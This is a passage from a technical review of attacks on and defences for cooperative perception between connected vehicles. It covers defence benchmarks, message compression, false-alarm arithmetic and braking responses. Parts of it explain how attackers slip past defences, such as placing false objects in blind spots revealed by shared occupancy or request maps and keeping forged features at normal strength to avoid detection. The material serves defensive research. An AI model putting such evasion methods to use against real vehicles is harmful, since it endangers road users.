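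The comparison overstates PRBI's advantage, because its search continues over several frames. With one attacker among five vehicles, PRBI needed about 2.3 frames at 2 checks each, or 4.5 checks in total, close to the 4.8 for the search by halves. With four attackers, it needed about 12 checks in total, compared with 8 for the search by halves. PRBI mainly spreads the checks over more frames, which helps with deadlines, but with four attackers it still needed up to eight checks in a single frame. This peak comes when the attack begins, because both groups may contain attackers and PRBI must split them further to find honest vehicles.

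The table shows AP@0.5 for the fusion network V2VNet, with two attackers among five vehicles.

| Condition | AP@0.5 |
|---|---|
| All vehicles sharing, no attack | 80.7 |
| One vehicle alone | 56.4 |
| PGD attack, no defence | 17.0 |
| PGD attack, with PRBI | 68.9 |

PRBI recovered between 79.4 and 86.9% of the AP lost to the attack, averaged over two IoU thresholds. The paper's abstract incorrectly gives these figures as percentages of the precision before the attack. Under PGD, a standard method of computing harmful changes step by step, AP@0.5 returned to 85% of its level before the attack. Collaboration normally adds 24.4 points to what one vehicle achieves alone, and PRBI preserved 12.6 of them, about half. Some loss is unavoidable because two of the five vehicles no longer contribute.

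PRBI becomes much slower as the number of vehicles grows. The estimate settled within about four frames with five vehicles, but took about 100 frames (10 seconds at ten frames a second) with 15 vehicles and up to 500 frames (50 seconds) with 20. In 50 seconds, a car at 50 km/h would travel almost 700 metres, and many of the vehicles around it would be different by then. The published procedure has no step for vehicles that join or leave.

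The similarity threshold is also too loose to protect individual road users. Suppose the previous frame contained ten objects and the new one contains the same ten plus a false pedestrian. The similarity is 10/11, or 0.91, so PRBI starts no checks. An attacker could hide six of the ten objects and still leave a similarity of 0.4. Ordinary changes between frames would lower these values somewhat. Hiding even one pedestrian can cause a death, although Yu and colleagues argue that an attack with high similarity has not affected perception much.

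### Fitting the checks into a frame

The defences differ in how often they repeat fusion and detection and in what they assume is reliable. The table assumes five neighbours, except for PRBI, which was tested with five vehicles including the ego vehicle.

| Defence | Extra runs per frame | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| ROBOSAC | 7.1 on average, up to 46 | The ego vehicle's detections are correct and the share of attackers is known |
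| CP-Guard | 6.7 on average, up to 8 | The ego vehicle's detections are correct |
| Checking one by one | 5 | The ego vehicle's detections are correct |
| GCP | 5 | The ego vehicle's confidence is accurate and false objects move unnaturally |
| PRBI | 2.5 on average during a search, up to 8 | The first frame is correct |
| CP-Guard+ | 0 | Real attacks resemble the training examples |
| Occupancy checks | 0, but more radio data | Honest vehicles can see the disputed ground |
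| MATE | 0 if neighbours also send boxes | Past behaviour predicts future behaviour |

ROBOSAC, CP-Guard and CP-uniGuard also need the ego vehicle's own detections, which take another run if the system does not already produce them.

On the test vehicle Wang and colleagues used for CP-FREEZER, an ordinary collaborative frame took 39 to 51 ms to process, and new frames arrived every 100 ms. If each PRBI check took another 39 ms, two checks would bring the total to 117 ms. PRBI's published procedure then runs detection again with the remaining trusted vehicles, which would bring the total to 156 ms. The real figures should be lower because the system extracts features only once per frame, but a vehicle could easily miss its deadline during an attack.

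Published timings vary too much to settle the question. In the CP-Guard+ tests, ROBOSAC processed a median of 20.8 frames a second, or 48 ms per frame, and CP-Guard+ processed 70.4. But in the CP-uniGuard tests, which used the same type of workstation GPU, the same research group reported that ROBOSAC took 1.62 seconds to check a group of five. All these timings apply only when detection finishes normally, and CP-FREEZER can stall any check that needs finished detections.

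### Attacks designed around the defences

Tao and colleagues built an attack called MVIG that chooses where and when to place a false object. It targets areas that the honest vehicles see poorly and stops when the risk of detection rises. The researchers tested it on simulated traffic against four defences, including two from their own group. The table gives the defence success rate in per cent.

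| Defence | Crude attack | Earlier targeted attack, false object | MVIG, false object | MVIG, false object kept for three more frames | MVIG, hidden object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROBOSAC | 100 | 12.0 | 14.8 | 37.0 | 12.2 |
| CP-Guard | 100 | 18.1 | 17.2 | 26.2 | 21.3 |
| GCP | 100 | 12.2 | 13.0 | 42.0 | 14.2 |
| Occupancy checks | 100 | 83.5 | 32.0 | 63.2 | 78.2 |

ROBOSAC, CP-Guard and GCP stopped every crude attack but were already weak against the earlier targeted attack, and MVIG hardly changed their results. MVIG mainly affected occupancy checks, whose success rate against false objects fell from 83.5% to 32.0%. The paper's abstract reports this drop as a 62% reduction relative to the original rate.

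Vehicles exchange occupancy maps to expose false objects, but the maps also help an attacker by showing which areas no other vehicle can see. Encrypting the radio link would not prevent this, because the attacker is an authorised participant. MVIG was much less successful at hiding real objects, since the attacker cannot move a real car into a blind spot.

False objects are easier to detect when they persist across frames. Occupancy checks stopped 63.2% of those that lasted for three more frames, about twice the rate for a single frame. An attacker often has to accept this risk, because the tracker rarely accepts a false object that appears in only one frame. MVIG also becomes less effective as honest vehicles collectively cover more of the road.

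*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* describes a different attack, which shifts a real car's position in the victim's list by up to 0.5 metres per frame. The tracker and the prediction program turn these small errors into a false course. For example, a car in the next lane may appear to be moving into the victim's path.

Occupancy checks miss such a small shift because the false box mostly covers ground that the real car occupies. A box 4 metres long and 2 metres wide, moved 0.5 metres sideways, covers only 2 square metres of new ground, and the check reports a conflict only above about 2.7 square metres. Methods that compare whole feature maps also miss it because the attack changes fewer than 0.04% of the cells.

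The researchers set each defence to flag 5% of honest cases. In the driving scenarios, occupancy checks detected 5 to 13% of the attacks. In separate tests on single frames, with shifts of 0.5 to 2 metres, ROBOSAC and MATE detected at most 5%, no better than random flagging. Using different networks in different cars did not help either. The attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases when the victim used another network and 73.3% when it used the same one.

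The effect on driving is less certain. The victim's software predicted that the other car would come within 3 metres, close enough to trigger emergency braking, in 19 to 50% of scenarios with simulated data and 7 to 11% with data from real roads. In a driving simulator, the attack caused unnecessary braking in 9 of 12 cases. A version that made an approaching car appear farther from the victim's path raised the risk of collision in 4 of 10 cases.

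The same study proposes a defence called PoseGuard. It selects objects that could affect the ego vehicle's path and whose position changes when neighbours' data is added. It then compares the vehicles' features only inside each object's box. The attack stands out there because the attacker usually has to make the false features two or three times as strong as normal to outweigh honest vehicles.

PoseGuard detected 58 to 84% of the attacks in simulated scenarios and about half of the attacks in scenarios from real roads. Comparing features takes less than 5 ms, but PoseGuard also needs the ego vehicle's own detections, which may require running the detector again. At a false alarm rate of 5%, checking one object ten times a second would cause a false alarm every two seconds on average.

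An attacker could avoid PoseGuard by leaving the false features at normal strength. In the single-frame tests, this lowered detection to 9–15%. It also reduced the attack's success rate from 75–94% to 42–68% of simulated cases, which is still high enough to be dangerous. Neither 2026 study tested CP-Guard+, so its performance against these attacks is unknown.

### One vehicle sees a hidden child

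Suppose a child is standing behind a parked van as the ego vehicle approaches with five neighbours. Only one neighbour, an honest car on the far side, can see the child, so no other vehicle can confirm its report.

Majority voting would fail here because five of the six vehicles report no child, so the program would delete the only correct detection. A voting filter needs to count only vehicles with a clear view of the spot, which would leave only one vote in this case. Tao and colleagues used a voting filter as a baseline in their tests of GCP.

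ROBOSAC might miss the child without flagging any car as an attacker. If two of the other neighbours are attackers and the program looks for an honest pair, it will choose two of the three honest cars, leaving out the one that sees the child one time in three. A larger group would reduce this risk but would take longer to find.

CP-uniGuard would not penalise the honest car, because its score ignores objects missing from the ego vehicle's own list. PRBI would also accept the report, since one extra object barely changes the similarity between frames. GCP would give the disagreement little weight. If the neighbour has been tracking the child for half a second, the motion check can also examine a full history. If the child has only just stepped into view, the report receives a penalty just when it is most urgent.

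Every vehicle except the honest car would mark the ground behind the van as unknown in its occupancy map, so the maps would show no conflict. But PoseGuard may flag the honest car's features as false, because the ego vehicle does not detect the child and those features differ from everyone else's at that spot. The researchers did not test this case.

The car on the far side could instead be hacked and report a child who does not exist. If the attacker has copied a child's features and movement well, the ego vehicle receives the same evidence as it would for a real child. CP-uniGuard and PRBI then accept the false child for the same reasons they accept the real one. The ego vehicle cannot distinguish the two cases by comparing the report with data from vehicles that cannot see the spot.

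The sender's past behaviour can still change the odds. Suppose one car in 1,000 is hacked and reports a false child behind every van, while an honest car sees a real child behind one van in 100. The probability that an unconfirmed report is true is

0.999 × 0.01 / (0.999 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 1) = 0.91

Rejecting all such reports would therefore be wrong in ten cases out of eleven. If the sender has often contradicted other vehicles, the chance that it is hacked might rise to 10%. Even then, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.009/0.109, or about 8%, that the report describes a real child.

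## Sharing less data between vehicles

Some checks on shared data need extra messages, but full feature maps already exceed the radio channel's capacity. Vehicles can send far smaller messages with little loss of accuracy. Smaller messages also change what a dishonest sender can influence and how much evidence the ego vehicle can compare.

### From 819 Mbps to less than 0.1

Suppose a feature map has 200 by 200 cells, each holding 64 four-byte numbers. One frame takes 10.2 megabytes, so sending ten frames a second takes 819 Mbps. Sending only 1% of the cells and shortening each number to two bytes cuts this by a factor of 200, to 4.1 Mbps. This is still two and a half times the 1.6 Mbps that Wu and colleagues measured for a channel that all senders share.

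| What the sender transmits | Kilobytes per frame | Mbps | Time to send at 1.6 Mbps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole map | 10,240 | 819 | 51 s |
| 1% of cells, two bytes per number | 51.2 | 4.1 | 256 ms |
| A 6-bit code for every cell | 30 | 2.4 | 150 ms |
| A 6-bit code and a 16-bit position for 1% of cells | 1.1 | 0.09 | 6 ms |
| Twenty finished boxes, 28 bytes each | 0.56 | 0.04 | 3 ms |

The receiver also needs the position of each selected cell. Positions would add less than 2% to the message in the second row, but they make up almost three quarters of the message in the fourth. Yazgan, Mueller and Zoellner (2026), in *Dense Coverage, Sparse Refinement*, calculate that positions take up half of the 2.9-kilobyte message in InfoCom, a recent method. A published message size that leaves out positions can therefore be half the true size.

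### Choosing cells with a confidence map

Hu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Where2comm*, introduced a widely used way to choose cells. Each vehicle runs its detection layers on its own feature map to get a confidence map, which gives every cell a value C between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to contain an object. It also sends a request map, R = 1 − C, which is high where the vehicle has seen little. A sender then ranks its cells by

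C<sub>sender</sub> × R<sub>receiver</sub>

and transmits the highest-ranked ones until it has used its share of the channel.

For example, suppose the sender detects a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.9 and the receiver with a confidence of only 0.1. The pedestrian's cell scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.1), or 0.81. A car that both vehicles detect with a confidence of 0.9 scores only 0.9 × (1 − 0.9), or 0.09, so the sender transmits the pedestrian's data first. In the first round of messages, the sender has no requests yet, so it uses only its own confidence.

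*Where2comm* reports better detection than two earlier methods on the simulated OPV2V dataset, with messages more than 100,000 times smaller. On the real DAIR-V2X recordings, Yazgan and colleagues list the method's messages at 2,415 kilobytes per frame, only 2.6 times smaller than a whole map. The saving depends on the dataset, the threshold for sending a cell and the method used for comparison. On V2V4Real, also real recordings, *CoST* (2025) reports that its cell selection typically cuts data about 60-fold, and up to 100-fold with negligible loss of accuracy.

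### Sending codes instead of numbers

A codebook is a list of typical cell contents that the sender and receiver both store. For each cell, the sender finds the closest entry and transmits only its code. A codebook with 64 entries needs 6 bits per cell.

*Residual Vector Quantization For Communication-Efficient Multi-Agent Perception* (Shenkut and Vijaya Kumar, 2025) uses several codebooks in turn, each encoding the error left by the one before. Suppose a cell held a single number, 7.3, and the first codebook contained 0, 5 and 10. The sender would choose 5, leaving an error of 2.3. If the second codebook contained −2, 0 and 2, the sender would choose 2, and the receiver would add 5 and 2 to get 7. On DAIR-V2X, 18 bits per cell matched or beat the original 8,192 bits.

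*Rate-Distortion Optimized Communication for Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes RDcomm, which gives the shortest codes to entries that often appear where the detector is confident. For detection, this cut the data by 83% compared with codes of equal length. To avoid duplication, the sender first transmits a rough version, about a tenth of the total data. A small network at the receiver estimates which parts duplicate what the receiver already has, and the sender leaves those out. On DAIR-V2X, RDcomm's AP@0.3 was 82 with 9,054 bits and 76 with 166 bits, which is less than a third of the length of the signature on an ordinary safety message.

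### Accuracy for each kilobyte

Yazgan and colleagues' method, CoBEVT-DR, combines a coarse map of the whole scene with detailed patches. It shrinks the map to 12 by 32 cells and sends a 6-bit code for each, which takes 288 bytes. It uses the rest of a 2-kilobyte limit for eight patches of 256 full-resolution cells, chosen by a network that predicts where detail will help detection most. The whole message is 1.87 kilobytes, so the measured channel, which carries 20 kilobytes in 100 ms, would have room for ten senders.

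The table gives kilobytes per sender and frame.

| Method | DAIR-V2X: KB | DAIR-V2X: AP@0.7 | OPV2V: KB | OPV2V: AP@0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole feature maps (CoBEVT) | 6,291 | 58 | 8,650 | 88 |
| Where2comm | 2,415 | 57 | – | – |
| CodeFilling (codebook) | 27 | 59 | 12 | 85 |
| CoSDH, reduced to a few kilobytes | 4.6 | 54 | 3.3 | 73 |
| One code for every cell | 4.6 | 52 | 6.4 | 85 |
| mmCooper (features plus boxes) | 3.8 | 57 | 9.4 | 88 |
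| InfoCom | 2.3 | 55 | 2.9 | 86 |
| CoBEVT-DR | 1.9 | 60 | 2.0 | 87 |

The ranking is less certain than it looks, because the researchers adapted several competing methods to their own setup. CoSDH scored 60 in their tests when it could send 175 kilobytes. A test that changed only the choice of patches provides better evidence. Random patches scored 57.3 and the chosen ones scored 60.4. The coarse map alone scored 55.4.

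Sharing only the final detection boxes takes even less data, but it improves detection less. On V2XVerse, another simulated dataset, sharing boxes raised mAP@0.3 from 57 to 59, while CoBEVT-DR's coarse map reached 65 with about 330 bytes and the full method reached 73 with 2 kilobytes. The scores for the boxes come from a different study, so a difference in detectors may explain part of the gap.

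Compression takes computing time. On an RTX 4090, CoBEVT-DR needed 40 ms per frame, while whole-map sharing needed 17 ms. The extra 23 ms is worthwhile for LiDAR frames that arrive every 100 ms, since a whole map would take half a minute to send at 1.6 Mbps. The same delay would exceed the 13.3 ms of slack in the earlier camera budget.

### When senders rate their own data

Where2comm's receiver multiplies each sender's weight at each cell by the confidence that the sender reported. If two senders would otherwise have equal weight, one that reports 0.9 counts three times as much as one that reports 0.3. A dishonest sender can therefore raise its influence by reporting high confidence. The receiver could instead compute the confidence from the features it receives, but an attacker can design features that produce a confident detection.

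An attacker can also use request maps to learn where the ego vehicle sees poorly. Withholding the maps would not fully prevent this. Tao and colleagues show that an attacker can run the detector on the ego vehicle's shared features alone, then again with the attacker's own features added. Objects detected only in the second run show where the ego vehicle's blind areas are.

*GLST* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found Where2comm very vulnerable to attack. A single attacker cut its AP@0.5 from 91 to 37, or to 4 with the cruder PGD attack. But the paper did not compare Where2comm with sharing full feature maps, which other attacks have also defeated, so its results do not show that sharing only selected cells increased the vulnerability. The attacks also altered features rather than forging the confidence map alone. In the CP-FREEZER tests by Wang and colleagues, Where2comm slowed down less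 than two of the other three fusion models did.

### Less overlap to compare

RDcomm is designed to send only what the receiver cannot see. The receiver has no data of its own to check such a message against. He and colleagues argue that sparse messages make cross-checking harder, but they did not test this by running the same defence on full and reduced messages.

Sending only selected data also makes it easier for a dishonest vehicle to hide an object. Honest vehicles omit most of their maps too, so leaving out a pedestrian may not look suspicious. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) estimates how far to trust each vehicle from the objects it reports, but it explicitly does not cover vehicles that withhold objects by claiming they cannot see them.

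Smaller messages could instead increase overlap by letting more vehicles share the channel. *Towards Vehicle-to-everything Autonomous Driving* (2023), a survey, cites experiments in which more honest senders reduced the effect of an attack. However, CoBEVT-DR's accuracy dropped with five neighbours as their compression errors accumulated. The benefit of overlap also disappears if the system removes duplicate reports to save more data. A coarse map of the whole scene seems a good compromise, because it takes 288 bytes and lets the receiver compare reports across the entire area. Nobody has yet shown that such a map is detailed enough to expose a false pedestrian.

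### Whether a small message restrains an attacker

An attacker who can send only codes from a fixed list has fewer ways to mislead the detector than one who can send any numbers. *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested HetPoison, an attack that hides real objects, on five systems that let vehicles with different sensors share data. The table gives detection accuracy (AP@0.5) on a version of the OPV2V dataset. The slow per-frame search takes seconds, far too long for a real attack, while HetPoison takes 2 ms.

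| System | What the sender transmits | No attack | Slow search | HetPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeFilling | Codes | 87.6 | 80.0 | 70.9 |
| HEAL | Full features | 86.6 | 27.7 | 20.0 |
| STAMP | Adapted features | 89.9 | 13.6 | 6.3 |
| UniTrans | Features that the receiver translates | 88.2 | 6.2 | 12.8 |
| GenComm | Two numbers per cell | 88.0 | 36.9 | 76.8 |

CodeFilling resisted attack far better than the others, and attacks prepared on other systems barely affected it. GenComm's very small messages did not protect it from the slow search, and on real recordings HetPoison also cut its score from 77.1 to 15.3. Rounding every number to 4 bits made messages smaller too, but left HEAL and STAMP as vulnerable as before. CodeFilling's protection therefore seems to come from the codebook rather than the size of the message. A small change to a cell often leaves its closest codebook entry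 unchanged, so the change has no effect.

The researchers treat 68.6 as close to the lowest score an attacker could force on CodeFilling, based on a search that changed codes freely. Their own attack reached 64.6 when they allowed larger changes, so the true limit is lower. The systems also differ in ways other than their messages, and the tests covered only attacks that hide objects. A codebook would do little against an attacker who wants to add a fake car, because it contains the codes for a real one.

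### GLST and attackers who imitate honest senders

GLST is a defence against Pretend Benign, an earlier attack whose altered feature maps look ordinary. The attack changes little where every vehicle is confident. It weakens the features of real objects that the ego vehicle barely sees and adds false objects where the ego vehicle has little evidence. With one attacker, the detector produced an average of 2.7 false boxes per frame, compared with 0.9 without an attack and 30 under PGD. Several attackers are especially hard to detect because their altered maps are similar and so appear to confirm each other.

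For each vehicle i, GLST computes three scores:

1. The global score comes from d<sub>i</sub>, the average difference between the vehicle's feature map and all the others, after shrinking and normalising them. The score is 1 − d<sub>i</sub>/d<sub>max</sub>, where d<sub>max</sub> is the largest such difference.
2. The local score covers only places where the ego vehicle's features are strong but its detector is unsure. GLST measures how far the vehicle's features are from a reference at three levels of detail. With up to three vehicles, the reference is the ego vehicle's own map. With more, it is an average weighted by the global scores.
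3. The structural score compares the pattern of features in the same places with the ego vehicle's pattern.

The overall trust is

t = 0.3 × global + 0.5 × local + 0.2 × structural

GLST multiplies each vehicle's weight in the fusion step by its trust value t, so a suspicious vehicle counts for less but is not excluded. For example, an attacker that scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 gets a trust value of 0.36, while an honest vehicle that scores 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8 gets 0.75. The attacker therefore keeps about half the honest vehicle's influence. The relative difference was much larger in a test with two attackers, where trust averaged 0.02 for attackers and 0.32 for honest vehicles.

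The table gives AP@0.5 under Pretend Benign. LUCIA is an earlier defence that relies on differences between feature maps, much like GLST's global score.

| Defence | 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 3 attackers | 4 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 22 | 17 | 9 |
| ROBOSAC | 49 | 75 | 66 | 50 |
| LUCIA | 85 | 25 | 13 | 11 |
| GLST | 82 | 79 | 67 | 67 |

Against one attacker, GLST recovered 45 of the 54 points lost, and against four it recovered 58 of 82. LUCIA did slightly better than GLST against one attacker but failed against two, as the theory of mutual confirmation predicts. Against four PGD attackers, GLST and ROBOSAC both scored 68 and LUCIA scored 0. The attackers worked independently, so GLST's performance against a coordinated group is unknown.

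At the stricter AP@0.7, GLST scored 61 with one attacker and 50 with four. In the earlier comparison of sharing methods, a single vehicle scored 67 on OPV2V without shared data. The two setups differ, but ignoring all data from neighbouring vehicles might have worked better than GLST.

The scores are also relative, so they can penalise honest vehicles even without an attack. Whichever vehicle differs most from the others gets a global score of 0. The only car that can see a child behind a van could lose influence for this reason. With only one neighbour, the formulas give that neighbour the lowest possible score on all three tests, whatever it sends. He and colleagues do not report accuracy with GLST switched on and no attackers, which would show how much this matters.

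The GLST paper calls the method lightweight but reports neither its running time nor its effect on message size. GLST does not rerun the detector, so it is probably faster than ROBOSAC. It adds no messages of its own, but its effect on message size is less clear because its equations compare whole feature maps, whereas Where2comm sends only selected cells. If the receiver needs the whole maps, Where2comm's bandwidth saving is lost. If GLST compares only the selected cells, two honest vehicles may appear to disagree because they chose different ones.

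### Bytes that a defence adds

Defences such as ROBOSAC and GCP use only messages that the ego vehicle already receives. Others require extra data, which is large relative to a 2-kilobyte message even though it is small relative to a full feature map. The uncompressed 4-kilobyte occupancy map described earlier is twice the size of a CoBEVT-DR message. If neighbours also send their final bounding boxes for comparison, twenty boxes add 560 bytes.

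Trust scores take little space. A vehicle could report on ten neighbours in 90 bytes, using an 8-byte certificate digest and a 1-byte score for each. But an attacker can give honest vehicles bad scores, so receivers would have to decide whose scores to trust.

An extra view of a disputed place would be more informative. In CoBEVT-DR's format, a detailed patch about 26 metres square takes 198 bytes. Requesting one patch from each of three neighbours would add about 600 bytes, plus the requests and signatures. It would also take another exchange of messages, and Yazgan and colleagues assume 10 ms for each transmission. The extra views would help only if at least one honest neighbour could see the place.

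### Lost and late messages that look like attacks

A lost message removes the sender's objects from the merged list, just as if the sender had withheld them. Numbering the messages would let the receiver notice that one is missing and avoid treating the sender as having withheld objects. Occasional missing messages do little harm to accuracy. When Yazgan and colleagues gave each sender a limit that varied between 0, 1 and 2 kilobytes per frame, where 0 meant no message, AP@0.5 on OPV2V fell only from 95.5 to 92.0.

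Late messages are more confusing because they show objects in the wrong places. A car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres in 100 ms. If the car is 4 metres long, its old and new boxes have an IoU of 0.48 after 100 ms and only 0.18 after 200 ms. A check that requires an IoU of 0.5 would count this one real car as both a missing object and a false one. A 36 ms delay makes the car's reported position wrong by 0.5 metres, as much as the position attack described earlier shifts it in one frame.

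Delay hampers the attacker much less than it hampers perception. When HetPoison used data from the ego vehicle that was five frames old, AP under attack rose by at most 1.6 points. Even without an attacker, a 200 ms delay lowered CoBEVT-DR's AP@0.5 by about 12 points.

Few studies address both communication faults and malicious senders. Hu and colleagues note in the CP-uniGuard paper that most research on communication faults has not considered malicious senders, while Tao and colleagues assume that attackers do not add delays. A receiver can use a message's signed time stamp to move each object forward along its course and to allow a larger position error for older messages. But the sender writes the time stamp, so an attacker could make a new message look old to be allowed a larger error. Rejecting messages beyond a fixed age would limit this, but it would also discard late reports from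 honest senders when the channel is busy.

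## What the vehicle does after an alarm

When a check flags a message, a sensor or a late result, the car is still moving, and its software must decide how to keep driving. Every response gives up either information or progress along the road. A false alarm causes the same loss as a true one, so the right response depends partly on how often the check is wrong.

### What each response loses

| Response | What the car still has | What it loses |
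|---|---|---|
| Drop one sender | Its own sensors and data from other senders | Anything only that sender could see |
| Use only its own sensors | Everything in its own view | Every object hidden from it |
| Reuse the last good frame | Known objects, moved forward along their courses | Anyone who has appeared since |
| Slow down | All its data, and more time to react | Travel time, and some distance from the car behind |
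| Stop | Little need for further perception once stationary | The journey, and often the lane for everyone else |

A vehicle can rely on old data only briefly. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) works through a case in which a car approaches a stopped one. The tracker keeps the stopped car in its list until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. At ten frames a second, the old data would last 0.9 seconds, leaving half a second to notice the problem and act.

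A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared (m/s²) from 50 km/h travels another 16 metres before it stops, and it still needs perception over that distance. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes software that checks each planned path before the car follows it. If no path passes, the software brakes cautiously, without requiring the braking itself to pass the check.

Other responses, such as those of ARES and MirrorGuard, change how perception works while the car keeps driving. *Self-Healing Hybrid Control as a Proxy for Detection and Mitigation* (2025) applies a similar idea to cruise control for cars that follow each other closely. Its system runs two versions of the controller on different sets of sensors. Both give the same commands when there is no attack, so switching between them should avoid the worse driving that such switching often causes.

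A car can also carry a backup perception module. In *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a monitor that compared software hashes detected a malicious update within 0.030 seconds, and the system restored the trusted configuration within 0.002 seconds. In a physical test, the vehicle kept driving with its backup module and stopped correctly at a stop sign ten seconds after the attack began. This approach works well against altered software but would help less against a projected image of a pedestrian, because the backup would receive the same input.

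### Thirty-six false alarms an hour

Suppose a monitor wrongly raises an alarm on 0.1% of ordinary frames. At ten frames a second, the car processes 36,000 frames an hour, so it gets 36 false alarms. If it slows down for five seconds each time, it spends three minutes of every hour driving slowly for no reason. Some monitors have higher false alarm rates, such as DetectorGuard's 2.4%, which would produce 864 false alarms an hour.

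The vehicle could reduce false responses by acting only after three alarms in a row. If errors in different frames are independent, the chance of three false alarms in a row is 0.001³, or one in a billion, which means one false response in about 28,000 hours of driving. Waiting for the third frame delays the response by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres.

The rule also makes the monitor less sensitive. If it recognises an attack in 80% of frames, the chance that it does so in all three particular frames is 0.8³, or 51%, so about half the responses would come later than 0.2 seconds.

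### Errors that last for many frames

The figure of 28,000 hours is far too optimistic, because errors in consecutive frames usually have the same cause. The reflection or bush that caused the detector's error hardly changes in a tenth of a second, and neither does the network processing it.

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann et al., 2026) describes two long-lasting perception errors from recorded drives. In one, the tracker listed a nonexistent object about 20 metres ahead of the car for 19 seconds. In the other, a different detector missed a real car in the same lane for about 16 seconds. A car counts as missed if no detected box has its centre within 2 metres of the real car's centre, so the detector may have reported it slightly out of place. A three-frame rule would have filtered out neither error. A monitor that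 compared the object list with another sensor could have raised an alarm, true or false, for just as long.

Even a weak link between frames can make false responses much more common. Suppose that after each false alarm there is a 50% chance of another in the next frame, while the overall rate stays at 0.1%. The 36 false alarms an hour then come in about 18 runs. A quarter of these last at least three frames, so the car makes 4.5 false responses an hour, about 125,000 times as many as the independent calculation predicts. Engineers therefore have to measure how long false alarms last in ordinary driving, because they can't work it out from the rate per frame.

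### Emergency braking under LiDAR attack

Most of the evidence on defences comes from recorded data, where a wrong detection has no effect on what happens next. In a closed-loop test, a simulated or real vehicle acts on its detections, so an error can lead to a collision or an unnecessary stop. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) reports closed-loop tests of two common controllers in a simulator. One brakes hard when the estimated time to collision falls below 1.2 seconds. The other is a cruise control that stays at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front.

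The researchers first ran six scenarios 120 times each without an attack. Four of these were motorway driving, stop-and-go traffic, cars cutting in and a parked car partly blocking the lane. None of these four produced a collision, and the car made emergency stops only for real hazards. They then inserted the kinds of errors that objects placed by an attacker can cause.

| Inserted error | Driving | Outcome |
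|---|---|---|
| Car ahead vanishes for more than 0.4 s | Motorway | Collision in 27.3% of runs |
| Car ahead vanishes | Stop-and-go | Gap under 1 metre in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% normally |
| False obstacle appears | Motorway | Emergency braking in 41.8% of runs |
| Distances 20% too long | Motorway | Braking 0.5 s late on average |
| Detections flicker between frames | Several scenarios | Repeated braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs |

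The collisions happened after the vanished car reappeared. The controller treated it as a new object and restarted its assessment, which delayed braking by an average of 0.6 seconds. A controller that kept the car in memory would have braked sooner.

Ganiuly and colleagues then tried simple safeguards that leave perception unchanged. Requiring an obstacle to be present for three consecutive frames before emergency braking cut false braking by 63.7%, because nearly three quarters of the phantoms that caused braking had lasted less than 0.3 seconds. An attacker who kept a phantom in view for longer would get past the rule. The researchers do not report how much the rule alone delayed braking for real obstacles.

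Slowing down whenever detections became unstable cut motorway collisions from 27.3% to 9.4% of runs and made journeys 6.8% longer. This is some of the best evidence for slowing down, since the car did not have to detect an attack first. With all the safeguards on, collisions across all scenarios fell by 68.9% and false emergency braking by 54.1%.

The percentages describe what the controllers do once an error has occurred. They don't show how often an attacker could cause one, because the researchers put the errors directly into the detector's output. It is also puzzling that the car made emergency stops in 6.1% of the baseline runs, because the shortest time to collision in any of them was 1.6 seconds, which should not have triggered the brakes.

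### Monitors that watch timing and output

A monitor could use the measurements from Nguyen, Lee and Husain's small research cars, described earlier. In ten trials per attack, altering the steering command moved the steering by 0.72 on average on the car's own scale, compared with 0.02 in normal driving, and added only 2% to processing time. Dropping camera frames cut the frame rate by 75% but moved the steering by 0.08.

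A monitor would do better to track frame rate than processing time. Nguyen and colleagues report that deliberate delays raised processing time by an average of 1,317%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −1,104% to 3,738%. The interval for the drop in frame rate is much narrower, at 71 to 80%. The cars ran no monitor during the tests, so the study could not measure false alarm rates, and it did not record collisions.

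The evidence for other monitors is also incomplete. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes two monitors, one that compares the outputs of different perception networks and one that looks for unfamiliar scenes. Both worked in a first qualitative trial, but the researchers had not yet tested the automatic switch to a fallback. *TRIM* (2026) tracks a LiDAR detector's internal statistics over several frames to predict when the detector will miss an object. In the simulated drives of *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, PoseGuard flagged all 22 attacked runs, though the researchers had set it to accept a 5% false alarm rate in their other tests.

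*Dual Stress* (2026) tests what happens after an alarm, though the alarm comes from a monitor of a navigation controller, not from an attack detector. The researchers replayed 85 simulated scenarios and braked fully from the moment of the alarm, which avoided the collision in 82. They had not yet tested braking at times when no alarm had sounded. Full braking prevents many collisions whenever it starts, so the result doesn't yet show how much the alarm's timing contributed.

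### One pedestrian ahead and ten distant cars

Suppose a test contains 100 objects. One detector misses ten parked cars far down the street, and another misses only a pedestrian in front of the car. The second detector has higher recall, 99% compared with 90%, even though a car relying on it would hit the pedestrian.

Kaul and colleagues replace the count with the braking each error would demand. For a stationary object at distance R, a car at speed v with a reaction time t must brake at

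a = v² / (2(R − vt))

A car travelling at 50 km/h with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds must brake at 8.9 m/s² to stop for a pedestrian 15 metres ahead, which is close to the assumed braking limit of 10 m/s². If the detector misses the pedestrian for one more frame at ten frames a second, the required braking rises to 10.2 m/s². If the car instead waits 0.2 seconds for three detections in a row, it rises to 12.0 m/s². In both cases the car cannot stop in time. To stop for a parked car 50 metres ahead, it needs to brake at only 2.1 m/s².

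For a missed object, the score is the highest braking demand while the detector misses it. For a phantom, the score is the average braking demand multiplied by the phantom's duration, which gives a loss of speed. The 19-second phantom scored 7.2 metres a second, or 26 km/h, although the braking demand was never high.

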